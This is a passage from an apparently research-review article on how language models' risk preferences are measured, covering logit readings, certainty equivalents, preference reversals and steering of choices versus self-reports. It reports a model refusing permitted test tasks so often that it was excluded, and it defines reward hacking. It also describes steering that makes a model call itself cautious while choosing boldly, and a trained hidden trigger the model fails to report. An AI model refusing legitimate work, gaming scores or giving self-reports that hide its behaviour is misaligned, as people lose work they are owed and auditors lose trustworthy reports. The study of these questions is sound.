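$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \frac{\text{target gap}}{b},$$

where $b$ is a constant that the researcher sets. DPO adds the target preference to the model's existing one, so the measured β would be an average of the two, weighted by their scales. If someone used DPO with $b = 1$, a target κ of 1 and a target β of 0.0001 on Gemma 4 31B, whose own κ is 1.48 and β is 0.0045, a perfect reading would return about 0.0027. Supervised fine-tuning replaces the old gap instead, so it suits this kind of check better.

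### Before and after instruction training

Wang and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. They fitted several utility formulas to each untuned model's choices and recorded how many new choices the best one predicted:

| Model | Training | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text prediction only | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instructions | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Text prediction only | 74.9% |
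| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instructions | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Reasoning | 60.1% |

They conclude that instruction training makes choices more consistent with a utility function, while every formula fits the reasoning-trained models worse. The comparison has two weaknesses. They sampled answers at temperature 0.7, so a model with a small κ would look inconsistent even if its gaps followed a formula exactly. They also prompted the models differently; for instance, the DeepSeek model's prompts included sample questions with answers before each choice.

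The 93.9% for Llama Instruct depends heavily on how the formula treats noise. The constant-ω formula predicted only 55.8% of its choices, barely better than chance. The Epstein–Zin formula, which economists designed to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, predicted best. For a single gamble, with the fitted parameters, it reduces to the certainty equivalent of a chooser with a constant ω of about 3.5.

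For any given ω, the two formulas therefore rank gambles in the same order and differ only in the size of the utility differences between them. The lotteries had expected values of \$100 to \$1,000, and at an ω of 3.5 the constant-ω utilities of two such gambles usually differ by a millionth or less. Apesteguia and Ballester warned about this vanishing difference, and it probably explains most of the gap between 55.8% and 93.9%.

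The portfolio method could test the effect of instruction training more directly, since both versions of Llama 3.1 8B are open-weight. Running the same menus through both would show whether instruction training changes β, raises κ, or makes the gaps follow the formula more closely, three effects that sampled choices tend to mix.

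## Comparing the reading with reasoned choices, prices and actions

### Risk aversion after step-by-step reasoning

Someone who asks a model for investment advice usually gets some reasoning along with the recommendation. To check whether the β from one-letter answers also describes choices made after reasoning, Buchanan and Foster told four of their open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and estimated κ and β again. The last two columns, calculated from β, give the expected return a chooser would need to move from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 40% standard deviation.

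| Model | β, direct | β, after reasoning | κ, direct | κ, after reasoning | Return needed, direct | Return needed, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 22.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 18.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 12.3% | 13.0% |

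All four models stay risk averse after reasoning, but β falls by more than 40% in Ministral and Llama and rises by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. For four of the six pairs of models, the one-letter reading correctly predicts which model is more risk averse after reasoning. It does not predict that Gemma 2 becomes the most risk averse.

For Llama and Ministral, the estimates of β with reasoning lie within the range that three prompt wordings gave without reasoning, so reasoning changed β no more than rewording the prompt did. Gemma 2's estimate with reasoning (0.0097) is above the highest of its three estimates without it (0.0079), so reasoning may have made it more cautious. But Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning and tried only one wording with reasoning.

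A user would notice the rise in κ more than the change in β. In the example menu (5% with a standard deviation of 10% against 12% with 20%), the formula predicts that Llama chooses the 12% portfolio 53% of the time when it answers directly and 71% of the time after reasoning. Changing only β would raise the 53% to 55%, while changing only κ would raise it to 64%.

### Models trained to reason

Asking a small chat model to explain itself is different from training a model to work through problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones, 20 in all, and gave the same choices to 360 people.

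The choices came from three pairs of gambles. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the two gambles, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, how the prompt described the gambles, and whether it asked for an explanation. They gave each model each version ten times at temperature 1. They calculated how closely each model's choices across versions correlated with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff.

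For the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Reasoning models also chose nearly the same way in both orders, while the order strongly affected conversational models. Prompting models to reason did not bring this consistency in the portfolio study, where the first-slot premium grew in three of the four small models and became a bias towards the second slot in Qwen 3 8B.

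Pairs of related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B behaves like a conversational model, while its mathematical variant is much closer to expected value. This seems to conflict with a finding by Wang, Li and Chen that utility formulas predicted the choices of Qwen2.5 Math 7B less well than those of the instruction-tuned version. Their formulas include expected value as a special case, so they should have easily predicted the choices of a model that followed it. The two studies used different prompts and gambles, and neither study explains the conflict.

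Ge and colleagues also found that models usually came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence justification than when asked for the choice alone. Forcing a model to answer with one letter resembles the choice-only condition, so the model may depart further from expected value than it would when giving a user ordinary advice.

Models' choices also depend on how the prompt describes a gamble. Some prompts stated the probabilities, as in a 70% chance of \$100, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from the same gamble. All the leading models moved away from expected value when given past payoffs, and the conversational ones moved much further. Portfolio menus state the expected return and standard deviation, but an investor more often has a record of past returns. A conversational model's β from the menus may therefore not describe how it would choose between two funds based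 on their past returns.

The study used only three pairs of gambles, too few to estimate a β that could be compared with the portfolio estimates. A high correlation with expected value is also compatible with mild risk aversion, because a chooser with a small β takes the same gamble as a risk-neutral one when the expected payoffs are far enough apart.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

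A researcher can measure risk preferences without offering a choice, by asking what price the model would accept for each gamble. If a single utility function determines both its prices and its choices, the model should put the higher price on the gamble it would choose, because the gamble with the higher utility also has the higher certainty equivalent.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people tend to choose a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a big prize, but ask a higher price for the second. This pattern is called preference reversal.

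Suppose one gamble gives a 90% chance of \$10 and another a 30% chance of \$30. Both have an expected value of \$9, but the average squared payoff is 90 for the first and 270 for the second, so the utility formula values them at 9 − 90β and 9 − 270β. Someone who chooses the 90% gamble but puts a higher price on the 30% gamble therefore looks risk averse in her choice, which implies a positive β, and risk seeking in her prices, which imply a negative one.

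Language models showed the same pattern in a preregistered experiment that its author posted to an online forum for comment. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of gambles like the one above. Each question was asked ten times, and every choice and price came from a separate conversation.

To measure disagreement, let $p$ be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble and $q$ the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble is higher than one for the riskier gamble, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is

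$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

The first term covers the classic reversal, and the second covers the opposite case, in which the model chooses the riskier gamble and prices the safer one higher. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.35, the reversal rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59, or 59%.

Random answers also produce inconsistency. A model that is indifferent in both tasks has $p = q = 0.5$ and a rate of 50%, although its choices and prices don't conflict in any systematic way. The experiment therefore includes a lower bound, which works out as $|p - q|$. It is zero for the indifferent model and 45% in the example. The table gives averages over the four models at the lowest and highest reasoning settings:

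| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning cut the part above the lower bound from about 14 points to under 4, but the bound fell by only a fifth. Reasoning therefore removed mostly noise and left most of the systematic conflict between choices and prices. The models could compare gambles, since they were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was better in every respect. They were inconsistent when one gamble had the better probability and the other had the larger payoff.

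One explanation, from research on people, is that asking for a price draws attention to the prizes because both are amounts of money, while asking for a choice gives more weight to the chance of winning. Models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and nobody has yet replicated it.

Buchanan and Foster collected only choices, so their β might not predict prices. It is easy to work out what it would predict. For the portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, the sure return $c$ of equal value solves

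$$c - \beta c^2 = 12 - 544\beta.$$

This gives about 10% for Gemma 4 31B and about 6% for Ministral 3 8B. Asking each model, in several wordings, what sure return it would accept would test both these figures and the models' ranking. There is some reason to expect the answers to agree partly with the figures, since the steering vectors that Zhu and colleagues built from Gemma 2 9B's choices were similar in direction to those built from its prices in the model's later layers.

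### Certainty equivalents across model generations

Certainty equivalents can also be estimated from choices, as Mikaelson and colleagues did to compare several generations of models. They had models choose between their 50% chance of 20 tokens (the game currency, not pieces of text) and a sure amount, which they varied in steps of one token. They asked for each choice 50 times and fitted a logistic curve to the share of sure choices. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

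The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less regularly, with GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. The spacing of the sure amounts probably explains the difference. A risk-neutral chooser prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. If it takes the sure amount when indifferent, its choice switches between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5.

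These answers are consistent with any certainty equivalent between 9 and 10. Putting the token amounts directly into the quadratic formula gives the gamble a utility of 10 − 200β, which equals the utility of a sure 9 tokens, 9 − 81β, when β is 1/119, or about 0.0084. Ten of the twelve estimates in the portfolio study are below that. Tokens and percentage points are different units, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of what the logit method would classify as risk averse would count as "risk neutral" on this test. Steps of a tenth of a token near 10 would narrow the range.

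Of the four frontier models in the closest comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 behaved differently. The figures below are in tokens:

| Model | Standard deviation of the certainty equivalent | Change when the order is swapped | Change when sure amounts appear together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
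| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by the study's definitions, although the study's text describes it as much more stable than the others. The first measure is a standard deviation and the other two are differences between prompts, so larger numbers mean less stability. Opus 5's certainty equivalent moves by nearly a token when the sure amount and the gamble swap places, which is large compared with the differences between most of the models.

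### When the choice is for someone else, or for more money

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens, which the portfolio study leaves vague. Its prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", which could mean the model's own money or the user's. These are the certainty equivalents for five of the nine models tested:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
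|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 give up about a fifth of the expected value when they choose for a person. If their β on portfolio menus shifted in the same way, one word in the prompt could change the estimate a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't distinguish between recipients.

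The models' risk aversion also depended on the amount at stake. In a separate test with dollar gambles, as the expected value rose from \$10 to \$10 million, the share of it that Opus 5 and Gemini would give up for certainty rose from about 5% to about 15%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%, even though the prompt stated the expected value. Portfolio menus use percentages and don't mention the size of the investment, so their β can't show this effect.

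Qwen 3 8B appears in both studies, and its results in the two are consistent. It has the lowest β of the twelve models on portfolio menus, and its certainty equivalents in dollars stay within 4% of the expected value at every stake. But this is only one model, and the dollar test's prompts included an instruction to reason first.

Mikaelson and colleagues then replaced abstract tokens with realistic situations. In one, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a projected return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The gamble has a higher expected return, 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse in this situation, though they were close to risk neutral in almost every other one. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen situations.

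This result is a problem for the logit method because investment is the one domain in which near-neutral models become cautious. Models have read a lot of financial advice, which Mikaelson and colleagues suggest gives them ready answers about prudent investing. A positive β on portfolio menus may therefore reflect what models have learned about portfolios and be a poor predictor of the risks they would take with medicine, crops or computing power. GPT-4o was the most risk-averse closed model in the portfolio study. In this benchmark, context moved its choices away from its purely numerical baseline in 10 of 21 tests, compared with one for GPT-5.6.

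Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often across the full set of tests that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself. When asked how much autonomy it should have, it refused 89% of the time if the prompt described the gamble first and 1% if it described the sure option first. A safety filter that gives no reasons produced the refusals, so they may be weak evidence about its risk preferences. A forced choice would hide this problem, because prefilling "I choose Option" would make refusal less likely and still produce a β.

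### A calculation or a taste

A chooser can give a risk-neutral answer because it doesn't mind risk, or because it compares expected values and picks the larger one. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models mostly calculate. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so calculating would explain why models became more stable and more risk neutral at the same time.

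Part of the evidence is that earlier GPT models were closer to risk neutral when they explained their reasoning and when they saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make expected value easier to calculate. The written explanations also support this. Two other models classified the explanations for 13,538 choices that departed from expected value and for a sample that followed it. Older models usually computed the expected value too, but more often chose against it because of details of the situation. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of GPT explanations that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not describe how a model reached its choice.

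Models were also stable, and risk averse, when a low outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording the prompt then moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the gamble's two outcomes, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in situations without a stated threshold. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are stable when the situation makes clear which rule to apply, whether that rule is to maximise expected value or never to risk closing the bridge.

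An estimate of a model's risk preference can be hard to interpret even when the model explains its choice. Opus 5 was offered a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or an even chance of 80 or 10, and it took the 14. The gamble's expected value is 45, so a certainty-equivalent estimate would indicate extreme risk aversion. Opus 5 wrote that it doesn't value autonomy for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that is its reason, it isn't avoiding risk, because it doesn't regard 80 decisions as a better outcome than 14.

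If "preference" means a regularity in choices, a model that always maximises expected value is risk neutral, even if it is only following a procedure. This holds only as long as the procedure applies. GPT-5.6 Sol was perfectly neutral with 20 tokens but cautious with \$10 million and with a pension fund, so the regularity on small gambles didn't extend to the decisions that matter more. A further test could describe two options only in words, without numbers. A model with a general tolerance for risk should still favour the riskier option, while a model that relies on arithmetic would have nothing to compute.

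The logit method is less informative for models that reason before they answer. The first letter of the visible answer comes after the reasoning, so even an exact logprob would mostly reflect a decision already made. Buchanan and Foster chose models that answer without a built-in thinking phase, but Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't switch reasoning off in several of the frontier models they tested. In most frontier models, choices in the benchmark also jump from always taking the gamble to always taking the sure amount within a single step. A researcher can still measure the switching point, but learns almost nothing about the strength of preference on either side of it.

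### Whether a hypothetical choice reveals a preference

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues say that a choice reveals a preference only if the model has to face the result. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios are imaginary, so by this standard they reveal no preference. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to Gu and colleagues' study, which asked models to imagine controlling a runaway trolley. The models had no reason to think the trolley existed, so Wang and colleagues count their answers as stated preferences.

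In the researchers' own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. In one experiment, it chooses between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as putting words in alphabetical order. Twenty models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. For long professional tasks, the researchers stopped the reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the model wasn't told this before it chose.

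This follows the practice of experimental economics, in which researchers pay participants according to their choices to give them a reason to answer truthfully. The practice is useful for studying risk because, as Mikaelson and colleagues note, most people are considerably more cautious with real money than in imaginary choices.

Others use the term as Buchanan and Foster do, for any preference inferred from choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask models to diagnose medical cases. They record the probability the model gives each possibility and the decision it makes, then infer how heavily it must weigh different errors for the decision to make sense. No patient is affected, but recording the probabilities separately is useful for measuring risk preferences, because it can distinguish a model that puts more weight on avoiding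 a missed diagnosis from one that gives the disease a high probability.

How much the dispute matters depends on how the model is used. A hypothetical choice is a reasonable sample of the advice an assistant gives when it recommends a portfolio, because the test response is a shorter version of the same kind of text. An agent that places trades faces consequences that the test leaves out. Wang and colleagues themselves cite the portfolio study as evidence that models' behaviour differs, so they don't regard hypothetical choices as worthless.

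Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their final number of tokens would determine how many extra processors someone received, how strongly someone's future replies would be steered towards helpfulness, or how many dollars a person got. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token game, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reliable shift. The researchers don't claim that the models believed these consequences were real, so the shifts show only that mentioning consequences tends to make models more cautious.

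Researchers could combine the two designs by making work the outcome of a gamble. A model might choose between converting 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius for certain and a coin flip between converting 10 and 30, and then have to do the resulting number. Running this on the seven open-weight models from the portfolio study, with the options in both orders, would show whether models with a higher β avoid the coin flip more often. The outcomes would be losses instead of gains, and people often treat risky losses and risky gains differently, so a mismatch would be less informative than a match.

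None of these studies measured β from a model's logits and then observed the same model taking risks as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues say future work will test whether the models' risk profiles from their study predict behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model games a task's score instead of doing the task.

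## Comparing the reading with what the model says about itself

Asking a model about its attitude to risk takes a few questions instead of several hundred portfolio choices, but the answers are a useful substitute only if they match the way the model chooses.

### Reading a questionnaire from the answer token

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked models directly whether they prefer risk or safety and told them to answer in one word. The researchers also asked for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

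Psychologists usually use longer questionnaires. On the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky activities, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities cover gambling, investment, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life.

A researcher can read these answers from the logits too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, scored each DOSPERT item from the probabilities of the rating tokens:

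$$s = \ln\frac{P(5)+P(6)+P(7)}{P(1)+P(2)+P(3)}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% to the ratings 1 to 7. Ratings 5 to 7 add up to 40% and ratings 1 to 3 add up to 35%, so the score is ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. This score is a logit gap between two groups of tokens, computed in the same way as the gap between all the spellings of "A" and all the spellings of "B".

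Reading logits gives a stated preference if the prompt asks the model to rate itself, and a revealed preference (in the hypothetical sense that Buchanan and Foster use) if the prompt asks it to pick a portfolio.

Questionnaires also have their own version of position bias. Every DOSPERT item counts a high number as risk-taking, so a model that leans towards high numbers looks risk-seeking. Repeating the questionnaire with the scale reversed would expose this, much as a mirrored menu does. The ratings also have no natural unit, so a researcher can't convert a 30 on the 0-to-100 scale into a value of β, and can only check whether the two measures rank models in the same order or move together.

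### Two risk tasks under the same steering

If a questionnaire and a task give different results, their prompts may have put the model in different states. Kocielnik and colleagues tried to remove this difference with activation steering, which Zhu and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 make riskier choices. Kocielnik's team added the same vector, at the same strength, while a model answered a questionnaire and while it performed a task. If one internal disposition governed both, a vector that changed it should have changed both the questionnaire answers and the task behavior.

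The tests covered four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and a reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B. Two tasks measured the models' behaviour.

In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down, and the prompt gives the number of loss cards, the points each gain card adds and the points a loss card subtracts. The model decides in advance how many cards to turn over. If there is one loss card, each gain card adds 30 points, and the loss card erases the gains and subtracts another 250, then turning 12 cards has a 20 in 32 chance of avoiding the loss card. The expected value is 0.625 × 360 − 0.375 × 250, or about 131 points, which is the maximum. Turning 24 cards loses about 8 points on average.

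In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is then lost. The model again decides in advance, this time on how many pumps to make.

For both tasks, Kocielnik and colleagues scored the model by the log odds that it goes past half the maximum, which is 16 cards in the card task. The score rises when steering makes a model bolder, but it doesn't show whether the model is risk averse. In the example above, the risk-neutral answer is 12 cards, which is on the cautious side of 16.

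For self-report, they used DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 items that never mention risk. They combined its five scores using an earlier finding that human risk-takers tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious.

The median probability on valid answers was at least 0.999 for the questionnaires and 0.98 for the card task, but only 0.04 for the balloon task, because the models rarely replied to it with a bare number. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that this low probability doesn't affect comparisons within the balloon task, since it stays steady as steering gets stronger. But 4% is a small basis for inferring what a model would do, so the card task is better evidence.

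### Where the steering vectors came from

They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

| Source of the vector | How they built it |
|---|---|
| Task instructions | Contrast "Take maximum risks" with "Be extremely cautious", or an intention to seek gains with an intention to avoid losses, while naming the task |
| The model's own choices | Contrast situations where the model chose many cards or pumps with situations where it chose few |
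| Descriptions of a risk-taker | Contrast someone who, for instance, bets large sums with someone who refuses to gamble |
| Personality profiles | Contrast a bold, open, careless character with a reserved, conscientious one, with no mention of risk |

For each vector, they ran the model once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two scores is the vector's effect.

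Adding any large enough vector can disturb a model, so they compared every vector with eight random ones of matched strength. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects, and counted it only if the result exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction. They repeated each measurement under 20 conditions, which varied the layers they steered, the way they built the vector, and an irrelevant role in the prompt, such as a makeup artist who reviews products.

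### Which vectors moved choices and which moved self-report

The effects in this table are medians, in units of the random vectors' standard deviation:

| Source of the vector | Effect on tasks | Tasks: cases past the threshold | Effect on questionnaires | Questionnaires: cases past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) | 24 of 32 |
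| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 | – |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 | 31 of 40, with personality profiles |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 | 31 of 40, with descriptions of a risk-taker |

A case is one vector type in one model on one task or questionnaire. Vectors from the two kinds of description changed how the models rated themselves in 31 of 40 cases but never changed their choices by more than the threshold. Vectors from the models' own choices changed their choices in every task case but barely changed their questionnaire ratings. The pattern is the same without the balloon task, because the own-choice vectors passed the threshold in all eight card-task cases and the description vectors passed it in none of 20.

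Only steering with task instructions seemed to change both the model's choices and what it said about itself, and much of the effect on choices came from wording. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible may just make large numbers more likely. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more vectors for shortcuts like this, including quantity words, the answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed these components from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, and what remained did not pass the threshold at any strength. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect.

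Weak steering probably doesn't explain why the descriptions failed to change choices. Even at eight times the original strength, their average effect on choices stayed within the range of the random vectors. In Qwen, some of the descriptions made the model more cautious with the cards. Putting the same descriptions into the prompt had a much larger overall effect than the original steering, but that effect was also mostly on self-report. The vector that Zhu and colleagues built from risk-related words similarly had little effect on Gemma 2's choices.

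Kocielnik and colleagues built the own-choice vectors from situations that differed in their stakes, so the vectors may partly encode "this is a good board" or "a large number comes next" instead of a taste for risk. A vector of that kind would change the number of cards without changing a self-description. The poor transfer between tasks supports this reading, since the vectors kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task. In one comparison, a vector from the balloon task raised the balloon score by 1.63 logits and the card score by 0.03. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general risk preference that its self-description does not reflect, because its choices show little sign of one.

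### Setting self-report and choice in opposition

The vectors that moved choices were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each vector whatever it shared with the vectors for the other channel, it kept between 92% and 102% of its effect. They could therefore mix one of each. Let $C$ be a vector that moves choices, $S$ one that moves self-report, and $w$ a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The combined vector, before they rescaled it to a standard length, was

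$$(1-w)\,C + w\,S \quad\text{or}\quad (1-w)\,C - w\,S.$$

The version with a plus sign should make the model bolder in both its choices and its self-report, and it moved the two in the same direction in 91% of cases. The version with a minus sign should make the model choose more boldly while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse when the researchers subtract the vector. It moved the two in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% to 89% across the four models.

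These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a small opposite movement counts as much as a large one. A model can also describe itself as more cautious after steering than before and still describe itself as fairly bold. Giving self-report more weight raised the rate of opposite movement from 66% at $w$ = 0.3 to 87% at $w$ = 0.7, but weakened the effect on choices.

Opposed combinations reached their intended state 14 percentage points less often than aligned ones. The difference was zero in Qwen and 29 points in Ministral, and it was larger when the choice vector also shifted self-report in the same direction as choices. So choices and self-report are linked, but weakly. For an auditor, this means that someone with access to a model's activations could make it describe itself as careful without making its choices any more careful.

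*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's account of an internal state as introspective only if it is accurate and also grounded, meaning that the account would change if the state did. When Kocielnik and colleagues steered a model with its own choices, whatever determined the choices changed but the model's self-description did not. By this standard, the models' reports of their risk-taking were not grounded in what drove their play.

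A language model's reports about itself can be grounded in its internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted vectors for concepts such as "all caps" into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. He stresses that the models usually fail.

### Models that describe what training taught them

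Other work first changes a model's choices through training and then asks the model about itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, always rewarding the same kind. The training examples never labeled either option as risky. According to the summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the models could in some circumstances report the tendency they had acquired, so that a model trained on risky choices described itself as risky.

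Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, which is also in the portfolio study. After training on risky choices, the model's answers to the direct questions matched its training in 100% of cases. They froze the model and trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds a small number of trainable weights. Adapting one layer this way worked as well as adapting every layer.

In one question, they told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way with lotteries and asked which way, so the model didn't have to identify lotteries as the relevant subject. They also found no sign that the model had a general ability to describe itself. Vectors for self-description about risk were nearly perpendicular to vectors for self-description about writing insecure code, and steering with the code vectors gave matching answers about risk only about 10% of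 the time.

Wang and colleagues propose a way a model could describe itself correctly without examining itself. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices and recorded what the training added to the activations for each token in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along nearly the same line for all tokens in both texts, so the training amounted to adding one constant steering vector. When they trained a steering vector instead of fine-tuning the model, the model also learned to describe itself correctly.

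They could partly interpret the vector. When they compared the vector from safety training with the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in several languages. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of caution, and that training learns a constant push in its direction that affects every later answer. The push would make the model more likely to choose the safe option from a menu, and more likely to say "safety" when someone asks which it prefers. The self-description would then be accurate and depend on the same internal change as the choices, even if the model never observes its own behaviour.

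Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It made the right choices almost every time on new examples, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues' models did better on this test. If the weaker result is typical, a model may be able to report a general tendency to take risks but not the conditions under which it takes them. For example, a one-word self-description can't convey that GPT-5.6 Sol is more cautious when the stakes are large.

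### Models that report their own decision weights

The word "cautious" is too vague to compare with a measured β. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh each feature of an option. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 choices per character but not the weights.

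Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights that the models actually used by fitting a logit formula to new choices, which is the method Buchanan and Foster use for closed models. In separate conversations they asked the models to report the weights. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights in use:

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
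| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and the low correlations before training confirm this. The models also had no earlier choices in the same conversation to look back on. The highest correlation researchers have observed between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

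A model can reach a correlation of 0.54 by reporting only the sign of each weight, even if some of the signs are wrong. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, the correlation is 0.87 when every sign is right, 0.75 when 93% are right, and 0.54 when 81% are right. The averages are therefore compatible with models that can report the direction of most weights but little about their size. Estimating β requires the ratio of two weights, so a report of this quality could show that a model is risk-averse without showing whether its β is 0.003 or 0.011.

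The second round of training also improved reports about weights that the researchers had not installed. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This result is the most relevant to default risk preferences, but the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. The model's choices for a new character and its reports about them can both follow from the same beliefs about what such a person would want. A useful control would be to have another model guess the weights. If its guesses were as accurate, the reports would reflect shared common sense rather than knowledge of the model's own decisions.

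Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They note that training on the choices might also have taught the models to report the matching weights without examining how they made the decision.

### How both findings can hold

Changing a model's choices changed its self-description in one set of experiments but not in the other. The most likely reason is that the two sets changed the choices in different ways.

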